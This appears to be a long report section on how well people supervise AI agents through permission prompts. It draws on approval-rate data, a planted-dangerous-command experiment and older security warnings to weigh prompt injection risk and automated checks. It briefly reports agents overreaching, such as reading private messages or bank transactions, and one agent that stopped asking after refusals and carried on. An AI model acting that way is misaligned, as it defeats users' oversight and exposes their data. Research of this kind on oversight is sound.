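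Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed every command for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter can run almost any code. About 62% had switched the checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see, so people review a smaller share of the agent's actions than the rate suggests.

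*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent approve its own actions, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt told users too little. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. Because the study collected only reports of trouble, its figures can't show how often such approvals end badly.

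Even a prompt that fully describes an action may leave out what the user needs to judge it, because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, that information may lie outside the action. Suppose a user lets an agent read a folder of invoices in the morning and upload a file called "summary" in the afternoon. Each request is reasonable, and only someone who connects the two would wonder whether the invoices are in the summary.

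### Why a high approval rate does not prove carelessness

Anthropic suggests that a 97% approval rate means many users are clicking reflexively. They may well be, but the rate alone doesn't show it, because a perfectly careful user would also approve nearly everything.

If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 prompts include 10 dangerous ones and 9,990 harmless ones. Users also refuse some harmless requests, perhaps because they have changed their minds or want the job done differently. The table compares two invented users who each refuse 300 prompts.

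| | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 10 of 10 | 290 of 9,990 | 97% |
| Inattentive user | 1 of 10 | 299 of 9,990 | 97% |

Two users can have identical approval rates even if one stops every attack and the other stops one in ten. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which requests were dangerous.

Clicking quickly can also be a sensible use of time. If about one request in a thousand is dangerous, a user who spends ten seconds reading each prompt will read for nearly three hours for every dangerous request. That is worthwhile if it prevents the destruction of a company's database, but not if it only saves a copy of a hobby project. In either case, reading doesn't help if the user wouldn't recognise the danger.

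Some people approve everything because they have decided to supervise the agent in another way. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic figures showing that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, and that the share exceeds 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, which suggests that they are still supervising it. This can work well for ordinary mistakes, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but not for file theft, which can't be undone.

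### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic measured attention more directly by planting a request that everyone should have refused. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study, which took place in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

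The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, the program behind auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The company reported that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
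| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone let through 11% of the commands, as Willison noted, and the testers would have caught only six of those. Requiring both the check and the tester to approve would have stopped 943 commands in total.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check performed equally well throughout. This decline is consistent with habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. If fast clickers got through more prompts, more of them would have been in the later group, and some of the decline would come from who was in that group rather than from fatigue. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each tester saw the dangerous command, or how many testers each figure covers.

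The early figure is arguably more troubling. Five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command before they had seen many prompts in the session, so habituation during the study can't explain most of those failures. The testers may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, failed to understand the command, or assumed that nothing could go wrong in a test.

That last possibility is the main reason for caution about the 13.6%. Testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so they may have been indifferent to what they deleted. They might have stopped to read the command if it had named their own photographs. But they should also have been more careful than usual, because they knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a real attacker would try to make it look routine. With 1,053 people, chance could move the result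 by only about two percentage points either way, but these differences from ordinary work could move it much further.

The comparison with the check also leaves out false alarms. Anyone can catch every dangerous command by refusing everything, so a full comparison would include how many harmless requests the testers and the check each refused. Anthropic gives no such figure for the testers. In its earlier article, the company reported that the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in real use by its staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. Anthropic conceded that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, though few people in the experiment did so.

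Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had their own work at stake, which answers part of the objection to the experiment. But they had chosen how to supervise the agent, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. Anthropic was also arguing for making auto mode the default when it published both results.

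### How software practitioners decide

People who use agents at work describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission prompts. Respondents could choose several answers, and 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

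Most participants had rules of thumb about which prompts deserve attention. About three quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. They were less willing to approve requests that didn't fit the task, and many ruled some out entirely. For example, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

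These rules focus users' limited attention on the actions that can do the most damage, and they would catch a crude attack, such as a command to erase a disk. They are weaker against an injection that steals data. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more comfortable with read-only requests, but an agent has to read a planted instruction before following it and read a document before leaking it. The rule about unexpected requests helps only if the attacker's request looks out of place. If the task is to send reports to clients, one more email with an attachment would look normal.

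In the interviews, people described paying less attention as the prompts repeated. One said, "after that, I stopped caring". Another, who tried to read each request, found it exhausting, and a third complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. One participant hardly reviewed anything under a tight deadline. Several also relaxed when the agent worked in a controlled environment, and 82.2% of survey respondents were more willing to grant permission in that setting. The testers in Anthropic's experiment may have reasoned the same way.

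The researchers warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a preference. Some systems predict what a user would allow from what they allowed before, so if the user was tired or in a hurry, a few careless clicks would become a lasting permission. Refusing requests can also leave users uncertain. After one practitioner turned down several, the agent stopped asking and carried on, and the practitioner could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals.

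The survey respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and many were recruited through the researchers' contacts and online communities. People tend to report more care than they take, so more than the third who admitted to becoming less careful probably did so. Their answers are more useful for explaining how people choose which prompts to read than for measuring how well they read them.

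### Users without a technical background

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). They expected the difficulties the developers described to be worse for people with a less accurate understanding of how agents work. That seems likely for prompts that show commands. But agents for the general public can ask about actions that anyone understands, such as sending an email or spending $25, and they may ask less often.

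*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best test of such prompts. In the study, 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the agent attempted, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount.

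In one group, 34 people had to approve or refuse each of the 18 actions. They refused about 60% of those that went too far, and still let the agent do 94% of what it needed to. This is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but they had an easier job. They could understand every request, had only 18 to answer, and had reason to refuse more than a third of them. They were also judging an overeager agent rather than an attacker, and some of its extra actions may have been welcome, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved. Even under these easier conditions, 35% let the agent read recent bank transactions, the kind of information a thief would want.

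Showing fewer prompts did not help within such a short session. For a second group, a model approved 8 routine actions and left the other 10, including all 7 overreaching ones, for participants to decide. These participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt.

A third group of 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching requests. They approved 24 of the 56 requests to do things they had said beforehand the agent should never do. A specific request that sounds helpful may be harder to refuse than a general category. Yan cautions that the higher approval rate can't be attributed to the rules themselves,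 because this group saw only the requests that their rules passed on. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

The study lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or data, so it can't show what happens after months of use. That depends largely on how many prompts a product shows. Cursor, whose coding tool has a mode with an automated reviewer, says that only about 7% of chats in that mode interrupt the user. Someone who uses a consumer agent once or twice a week might see only a few prompts, with time for attention to recover between them. A daily user whose agent asks before each message and purchase would soon see more prompts than the students saw on their phones. Fewer than five notices a day made those students less cautious within three weeks.

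## How people have handled earlier security decisions

People were making security decisions long before AI agents existed. They had to choose whether to accept a list of permissions before installing an Android app, continue to a website their browser had flagged as dangerous, or run a macro (a small program stored inside a document) in Microsoft Office. The industry eventually changed all three prompts, usually after evidence that many people were not responding to them as intended.

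### The list before an Android installation

In 2011, Google relied on permissions instead of reviewing apps before people could download them from its Android Market. Each app had to declare which of Android's 134 permissions it would use, such as access to the camera or the contacts, and the user saw the list on the last page before installation. Users could either accept everything an app requested or do without the app.

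Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users for *Android Permissions* (2012) and watched another 25 install apps on their own phones. To avoid putting these 25 on their guard, the researchers met them in a coffee shop and said only that the study was about how people choose and use apps. Of 24 participants installing a coupon app, four looked at the permissions. Ten didn't look but knew the page listed them, and ten had never noticed the list. A similar share of survey respondents, 17.5%, said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

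Looking at the permissions would not have helped most of them much. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. On average, respondents got 21% of the questions right, although 53% of answers contained at least one correct option. In the coffee shop, participants explained the permissions of an app they already used, and on average, 39% of their explanations were correct.

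Many of the mistakes came from the layout, which put a broad heading in large type above each specific permission. One permission, listed under "Services that cost you money", let an app place phone calls. Thirty participants knew this, but 27 thought the app could charge purchases to their credit card. Another participant saw the heading "Personal Information" above a permission to read contacts and concluded that the app could get their passwords.

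People also struggled to tell what an app could not do. When Felt and colleagues asked whether the app could send text messages without the user's knowledge, 9 of 25 participants answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Even a participant who had done some Android development got it wrong, because he didn't know whether texting required a separate permission. Similarly, users who are told that an AI agent may request six folders can't tell whether it can also access their mail unless they know what other kinds of access exist.

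Five of the 25 participants did better. They knew about the permissions and explained at least 70% of them correctly, and two had turned down an app because of the permissions it requested. The researchers suggested that such people could protect everyone else by writing reviews, and six participants had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. Reviews work well for apps because everyone installs the same program. A reviewer can likewise warn people about an agent's poor default settings, but can't know what is in each person's mailbox or who might want it.

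The study also gives a reason to discount people's claims about their own caution. In the survey, 56.7% said they had rejected an app because of its permissions. When researchers asked in the interviews which app and why, only 20% could give details.

### Asking at the moment of use

Felt and colleagues saw a problem with listing permissions during installation, when users can't tell which function of the app needs each one. But frequent requests later on might teach users to accept everything. They also advised against letting users accept or refuse permissions one by one until people understood permissions better.

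Google nevertheless made both changes in Android 6.0, released in 2015. Apps had to request sensitive permissions, such as microphone access, while they were being used. Users could refuse one permission and keep the app. Later versions of Android added options to allow access only while the app is in use, or only once.

There was clear demand for finer control over app permissions. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera and colleagues (2015) recorded how apps used permissions on 36 people's phones and then interviewed the owners. At least 80% of them would have liked to block at least one request, and together they wanted to block more than a third of the requests.

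In *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs*, Bonné and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people for six weeks and asked about each decision immediately after they made it. Participants granted 84% of app permission requests, and refusal rates ranged from 10% for the calendar to 23% for the microphone. One of their main considerations was whether they expected the app to need the permission, and they were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they granted. Cao and colleagues (2021) studied 1,719 people in ten countries and regions and found that users were more than twice as likely to refuse an unexpected request as an expected one.

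The new requests were an improvement, because people don't need technical knowledge to notice when an app asks for something it shouldn't need, such as a torch app asking for contacts. But these studies measured whether decisions matched people's expectations, not whether they prevented harm. Cao and colleagues also found that people refused about half as often when the app explained its request. The explanations may have helped people understand the request, or the developers who write them may just be good at persuading people to agree.

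Checking whether an app's purpose explains the access it requests protects users from apps that ask for more than they need. It offers little protection from prompt injection, because an agent that sorts mail clearly needs to read mail, and the attacker exploits that access.

### Millions of real browser warnings

Browsers show two main kinds of full-page security warning. One appears when a site is on a list of known phishing and malware sites. The other appears when the browser can't confirm a site's identity from its certificate, a digital document that shows who runs the site. Someone may be intercepting the connection, but more often the site's owner has let the certificate expire or set it up incorrectly. In a talk on *Improving SSL warnings*, Felt also listed causes on the user's side, such as a wrong computer clock, antivirus software and the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks.

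Early experiments suggested that people ignored certificate warnings. In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine and colleagues showed certificate warnings to 100 people while they looked up information online. On a bank's website, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 continued past the warning, as did 55% of those using Firefox 3, which had a more forbidding one. Lorrie Cranor, one of the researchers, told SC Magazine, "People don't read warnings and don't understand them when they do read them."

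Laboratory studies can exaggerate this, because participants may feel safe or want to finish the task. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, more than 40% of their participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used reports from people's own browsers to measure how often Chrome and Firefox users clicked past security warnings to the site. It covered 25.4 million warnings shown in the spring and early summer of 2013.

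| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The best evidence that ordinary people will act on a security warning comes from users whose own computers and accounts were at stake. They stayed away from the site after between 77% and 93% of malware and phishing warnings. The data came only from users who had agreed to share it or who used test versions of the browser that share it by default. The researchers thought these users might be less cautious than average, in which case users as a whole would heed the warnings more often than these figures show.

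Akhawe and Felt emphasise that most users heeded five of the six types of warning in their study. But most clicked past the sixth, Chrome's certificate warning, which made up about two thirds of all the warnings. Applying the published rates to the number of warnings of each type suggests that users clicked past roughly 53% of the total.

The difference between the types makes sense given how accurate they are. The list of phishing and malware sites contains almost no mistakes, so users lose very little by trusting it. Certificate warnings are often false alarms, and people seem to have learned to treat them that way. Chrome users clicked past 81.8% of warnings about the most common certificate error and 57.4% of those about expired certificates, which were rarer. They also decided faster about the common error. This fits the habituation described in the previous section, although the difference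 could also arise because the two warnings appeared on different kinds of site.

Familiarity with a site may also have affected the decision. Chrome users ignored between 11.2% and 24.9% of malware warnings, depending on the week, while the rate for Firefox users hardly changed. Chrome blocked a whole page if any part of it, such as an advertisement, came from a listed source, whereas Firefox removed only that part, without showing a warning. The researchers think Chrome users sometimes dismissed the warning because they knew and trusted the site. Trust in a well-known company could mislead users of an AI agent in the same way.

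Few people looked for more information before deciding. Users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and nobody opened the technical details in nearly 11,000 Firefox warnings. Probably just as few people read the help pages that explain prompt injection.

### A redesign that people obeyed without understanding

Google then tried to improve Chrome's certificate warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues aimed mainly to help users understand the danger and, failing that, to steer them away from it. They replaced text about certificates, security credentials and the computer's operating system with a warning that the connection was not private and that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards.

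To test whether people understood the new warning text better, the researchers collected 7,537 answers to one-question surveys. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might lead to malware or let a hacker read the email. The share who correctly chose the hacker rose from 37.7% with the old text to 49.2% with the new, which is about what random guessing would produce. Another question asked what a hacker could see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% chose the correct answer, bank statements, whether they saw the old text or the new. Most people thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

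The new warning also looked different. The old one gave the safe and unsafe options equal prominence, while the new one had a bright blue button for leaving the site and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". The researchers tested four combinations of text and design on people using early versions of Chrome.

| Text | Design | Warnings that users heeded |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
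| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Better wording made almost no difference, while the new design nearly doubled the share of warnings that people heeded. When Google released the gray version to everyone in August 2014, the share rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty can't explain much of the improvement. Some people may have failed to find the link and given up, or switched to another browser, but Felt and colleagues could not measure this.

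Google could recommend leaving the site because it had no stake in the visit and leaving was nearly always safe. A company that offers an AI agent wants people to use it. If it puts "Turn on" on a bright button and "Not now" in small gray text, it can probably raise acceptance just as effectively, but users won't understand the risk any better. The number of people who switch on an agent may therefore reflect the screen's layout as much as their judgement.

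### The "Enable Content" button

Macros automate repetitive work, such as formatting a monthly report, but criminals also use them. Typically, a victim receives a document that looks like an invoice, with a note saying that its contents are protected and that clicking "Enable Content" will show them. Clicking it runs a macro that installs harmful software. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* calls macros a common way for attackers to deliver malware and ransomware.

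For years, the main safeguard against harmful macros in Microsoft Office documents was the user's decision whether to enable them. Cloudscout's *Microsoft Office default change* (2022), which reproduces a Microsoft notice to administrators, confirms that users could enable macros from the internet by clicking a button in a bar above the document. Office 2016 included a setting that let companies block such macros for their staff, but Sophos' *At last Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* pointed out that it was off unless an administrator turned it on. Home users and small offices without an IT department had to rely on their own judgement.

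In 2022, Microsoft removed the button for enabling macros in files from the internet. Users now see a notice that Office has blocked the macro, with a link to an explanation. They can still run it, but according to Thurrott, they must save the file and then unblock it manually. Microsoft withdrew the change that July because of complaints and restarted it on July 27, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022). Sophos called the change a small step that had taken 20 years. A reader replied that Microsoft was punishing people who help their co-workers, since sending a useful macro to a less skilled colleague was now a nuisance.

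No count of how often people clicked "Enable Content" appears to have been published, so the evidence comes mainly from how attackers reacted when Microsoft moved to block macros. The security company Proofpoint reported in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while their use of alternatives such as compressed archives, disk images and Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. Most of the fall came before the block was fully in place, so attackers were apparently responding to Microsoft's announcements. The figures don't show how many people became victims, and some of the harm surely moved to the new methods. But if users had reliably refused to enable macros, attackers would have had little reason to change methods because of the block.

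Macros resemble prompt injection more closely than the other two cases, because in both the attacker hides instructions in a document that the user has a good reason to open. But Office stores a macro separately from the text, so it can block the macro and still display the document, which isn't possible with an injection.

### Herley's case for ignoring advice

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thought the users who look careless in these histories were mostly being sensible. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), he argued that security advice takes up everyone's time, usually every day, while the attack it guards against harms only a few people. Following the advice makes sense only if it takes less time than it saves.

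His example is the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. He estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and assumed that each victim spent 10 hours sorting out the damage. The average loss per user was therefore

0.0037 × 10 hours × 60 = 2.22 minutes a year.

Someone who spends a minute a day checking addresses for phishing spends 365 minutes a year on it. That is 164 times as much time as they would save if the checks prevented every case. To save more time than they take, the checks would have to take less than 0.36 seconds a day, or less than 0.18 seconds if they prevented only half the cases.

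Herley left stolen money out of this calculation because American banks usually refunded it. Including it would have changed little, because he put annual phishing losses in the United States at $60 million, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online.

He applied the same reasoning to certificate warnings and could find no evidence that one had ever saved anybody from harm. This part of his argument has held up less well. Felt and colleagues cite later reports of real attacks that triggered such warnings, against Facebook users in Syria and people using Google and GitHub in China. For someone in an authoritarian country, one correct warning may be valuable enough to justify many false ones.

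Browser users' behavior supports Herley's broader argument. A phishing warning appears only when someone is about to open a site listed as phishing, and leaving takes a few seconds. The warning therefore easily passes his test, and most people heed it. Certificate warnings often fail the test, and most Chrome users ignored them in 2013.

One weakness in the calculation is that the 0.37% reflects the care many people were already taking. If everyone stopped checking addresses, phishing might become more common. Herley wanted experts to measure how many people each attack harms, drop outdated rules and direct advice to those most at risk, but he did not encourage people to ignore advice.

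### Whether the argument holds for an agent

This example applies the same calculation to an agent with access to a user's files. It assumes that the theft of those files would cause the user 200 hours of work and worry, 20 times Herley's figure. The yearly risks below are the earlier estimates at the lower attack success rate.

| Situation | Yearly risk | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 7,300 web pages, only injections seeking data harmful | 1 in 3.4 million | 0.2 seconds |
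| 7,300 web pages, every injection harmful | 1 in 2,900 | 4 minutes |
| Ten targeted emails | 1 in 17 | 12 hours |

Watching the agent for one minute a day takes about six hours a year. For someone whose agent only reads ordinary web pages, that is a waste of time, as Herley would predict. Someone who receives ten targeted emails would lose 12 hours to attacks, so watching would have to stop at least half of them to be worthwhile. In the HAT-Lab study, between 8.6% and 25% of participants noticed that something was wrong. At those rates, watching would save between one and three hours. On these assumptions, even a user under attack would be right to ignore the advice to watch the agent.

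Limiting what the agent can access is much more worthwhile. It might take ten minutes once, and the main drawback is the help that the user gives up. A person who expects attackers to send them targeted emails should keep the agent away from those files unless access saves more than about 12 hours a year. Someone who doesn't expect such attacks might reasonably allow access even if it saves less time.

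Herley's argument is weaker for agents than for phishing. He could ignore stolen money because banks refunded it, but nobody can undo the leak of a medical letter or the name of a journalist's source. A bank may also question whether a transfer was unauthorised if the customer had given the agent access to the account. Users who weigh only their own time against their own losses also ignore the possible harm to friends and clients whose messages are in the mailbox.

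Herley also believed that users collectively understood the risks better than the experts, because they could see that ignoring advice rarely led to harm. This was plausible for phishing, where victims tend to notice missing money, but it is much less plausible for agents, whose users get little feedback.

### The decisions compared

The table compares the earlier decisions with enabling an AI agent. The Android column describes the system as it was in 2011, and the browser column covers warnings about phishing and malware sites.

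| | Installing an Android app | Passing a browser warning | Enabling an Office macro | Enabling an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger visible? | Partly, if a permission doesn't fit the app | Yes, the browser names the site | Partly, if the sender or file looks odd | Rarely, and the attack may come months later |
| Can a third party vouch for safety? | Other users, in reviews | Yes, the keeper of the list | Sometimes, a sender the user can ask | Testers can rate the agent, but not the content it will read |
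| Does the user get feedback? | Sometimes, such as an unexpected phone bill | Sometimes, such as money missing after phishing | Yes after ransomware, seldom after theft | Seldom after theft |
| Is the harm reversible? | Uninstalling stops further access but doesn't recover data | Often, if a bank refunds the money | Backups restore files but don't recover stolen data | Switching off stops further access but doesn't recover data |
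| Is there a known base rate? | Not for a particular app | Yes, nearly every listed site is dangerous | None published | None for a user's own mail |
| Can the user accept less access? | No, though later versions allow it | No | Yes, by reading the document without the macro | Often, by limiting folders, sites or actions |

The agent compares badly in most rows of the table, particularly with the browser warning. When a user sees a phishing warning, someone has already examined the site and found it dangerous, so the user doesn't have to estimate the risk. The high rate of obedience shows that people will follow specific, reliable advice when doing so takes little effort. It doesn't show that they could judge the site themselves, which is the kind of judgement they have to make when asked to enable an agent.

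In some respects an agent is safer than a macro. A malicious macro does what its author wrote as soon as it runs, whereas a current agent ignores most planted instructions. The agent's maker can also improve its defences for all users at once.

The comparison with AI agents is least reliable when it comes to what people lose by refusing. Someone who leaves a phishing site loses almost nothing, and someone who refuses a coupon app can choose another. Someone who refuses an agent can lose far more, and a competitor's agent will probably have the same weakness. People who obey a browser warning may therefore still accept the risk of an agent, even if they understand both risks equally well.

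The earlier questions also concerned an app, website or document that already existed when the user answered, so other people could examine it and report what they found. Someone who enables an agent is making a decision about emails and web pages that nobody has written yet.

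## Whether clearer risk information would help

When Google put Chrome's certificate warning into plainer words, the share of people who heeded it barely rose. That warning concerned a site they were about to open. The risk on a screen asking users to enable an AI feature is harder to convey because it depends on mail nobody has written yet. Risk communication, the practice and study of telling people about dangers so that they can decide well, offers several methods that have worked in medicine and elsewhere, but most are designed for risks that someone has already measured.

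### Words for a chance

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Unlikely" means a chance below 33%, and "very likely" means one above 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested whether ordinary readers understand the words that way. According to Budescu (2016), almost 11,000 people read eight sentences from IPCC reports, in 17 languages, and estimated the probability each one conveyed, with a lower and an upper bound. Their estimates were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they understood "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable than it meant.

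Printing the numbers beside the IPCC's probability terms helped, but even then only 40% of people gave percentages that matched its definitions, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma. Budescu told them that people's own beliefs about the climate may have influenced their answers.

Numbers also have to be where people will see them. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), an online experiment with 924 participants, used the scale of probability phrases that American intelligence agencies have adopted. When the numbers stood in brackets after each phrase, participants' readings matched the official meaning 66% of the time, compared with 32% without numbers. Numbers placed behind a click or a pop-up helped little. A company that explains its risk words on a help page can expect similarly little improvement.

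OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" label is vaguer than any of these phrases because it compares the risk with an unstated baseline. But tying the label to a fixed scale would not make it precise enough. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" covers everything below 10%, which includes both the 1 in 17 risk estimated earlier for a user who gets ten targeted emails and the 1 in 3.4 million risk for a user whose agent only reads web pages. A user who should refuse any risk above 1 in 100 needs to tell these two risks apart.

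### Frequencies and what they count

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, argues that percentages confuse people mainly because they leave out what they are percentages of. In *Reckoning with Risk* (2002), he describes a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30 to 50% chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five patients in ten would have one, but many thought they would have a problem in 30 to 50% of their own sexual encounters.

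Gigerenzer recommends natural frequencies, which start with a group of definite size and follow it through each step. For example, of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 9 of them. It also gives a false alarm for about 89 of the 990 healthy women, so only 9 of the about 98 women with a positive result have cancer. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, 2007) reports that when 160 gynaecologists were given the same facts as percentages and asked what a positive result meant, only 21% chose the right answer. Most of the others put the chance of cancer above 80%. After the gynaecologists learned to convert percentages into natural frequencies, 87% got it right.

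Stating risks as counts would help users understand an agent's alerts. Suppose an agent reads a million web pages and 8 of them contain an injection, which is the rate Khodayari and colleagues found. A hypothetical filter catches 7 of the 8 and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless pages. It raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 is real. Someone who knows only that the filter catches nearly 90% of attacks would probably guess that most alerts are real.

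Frequencies can also mislead people when their denominators differ. Yamagishi (1997) found that people rated a disease that killed 1,286 people in 10,000 as riskier than one that killed 24.14 in 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. Companies that publish frequencies should therefore all use the same denominator.

Companies would also have to agree on what to count. They have published rates per attempt and per scenario, but users need the rate for people like themselves.

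### The drug facts box

The strongest evidence that clear figures can help ordinary people comes from drug advertising in the United States. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, both doctors, designed a one-page "drug facts box" to replace the dense summary in magazine advertisements. Its two columns compare people who took the drug with people who took a sugar pill. In the box for the sleeping pill Lunesta, people on the drug took 30 minutes to fall asleep, compared with 45 minutes for those on the sugar pill (WMRA, 2014).

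Schwartz, Woloshin and a colleague tested the drug facts box in two randomised trials with adults aged 35 to 70, according to HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers*. In one, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, with either the box or the usual summary. The better drug was chosen by 68% of those who saw the box, compared with about 30% of those who saw the usual summary. In the other trial, 219 people saw advertisements for drugs that prevent heart disease. Dartmouth Medicine reported that 72% of those who saw the box correctly identified how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of the comparison group. In the comparison group, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

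These effects are much larger than those Google achieved by rewording its certificate warning. However, the trials measured understanding and a hypothetical choice, not what people later took. Participants also had a strong reason to read the page, because that was their task.

An equivalent box for a mail agent would compare 1,000 people who connected it with 1,000 who did not, and show how many in each group had mail stolen within a year and how many hours the agent saved. A company could measure the hours, but thefts are much harder to count because victims may never notice them. Drug makers have figures for both benefits and harms because regulators demand trials before a drug goes on sale. Theft figures for a mail agent could also become outdated as attackers find ways around its defenses, which isn't a problem for trials of a heartburn drug.

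### Starting from what people believe

*Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (Morgan, Fischhoff, Bostrom and Atman, 2002) describes a method for writing risk messages that starts with people's beliefs instead of figures. Researchers first diagram how experts think the hazard arises and what can be done about it. They then interview people with open questions, to avoid suggesting answers, and use a questionnaire to find out how common each belief is. Finally, they write a message focused on the gaps and mistakes in those beliefs that matter for a decision, test it on new readers and revise it.

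Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, shows why the interviews are worthwhile. The gas soon decays, and better ventilation usually solves the problem, but an expert might never think to mention this. Some people believed that radon contaminated a house permanently, as they imagined nuclear waste would. They thought nothing could be done, so they had no reason to pay for a test, however well a brochure described the danger.

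This approach suits prompt injection better than the others because it can improve a message even when nobody knows the probability of an attack. Much of the early work has already been done. Some of Wash's interviewees thought a virus was harmless until someone ran it, so a good notice would tell people that a prompt injection can work without them clicking anything. It could leave out how a language model processes text, because knowing that wouldn't change anyone's decision. But Wash's interviews were about viruses and hackers, so a company would need new ones to learn what people now believe about agents.

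### What people made of a number about their privacy

Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, studied how people react when software estimates their risk. Their imagined tool scans a draft Reddit post and estimates how many people fit the personal details in it. "A woman in the United States" fits about 170 million people, and adding that she plays tennis leaves around 11 million. The smaller the number, the more easily someone could identify the writer.

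The researchers made comic strips about fictional Reddit users who needed advice but feared being recognised, such as a woman called Emma who wants help with an abusive former partner. The comics showed five versions of the tool's display: the bare number; a meter; a rating of low, moderate or high; separate ratings for different kinds of people who might recognise the writer; and a breakdown by personal detail. Each of 44 American Reddit users read three comics and wrote what happened next, which produced 132 stories.

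In 98 of the stories, the display changed how the character saw the risk, and in 63 of those it also caused worry or distress. Most often, in 87 stories, the character edited the post and went ahead with it. In 25, the character gave up on posting, deleted what they had written or left Reddit.

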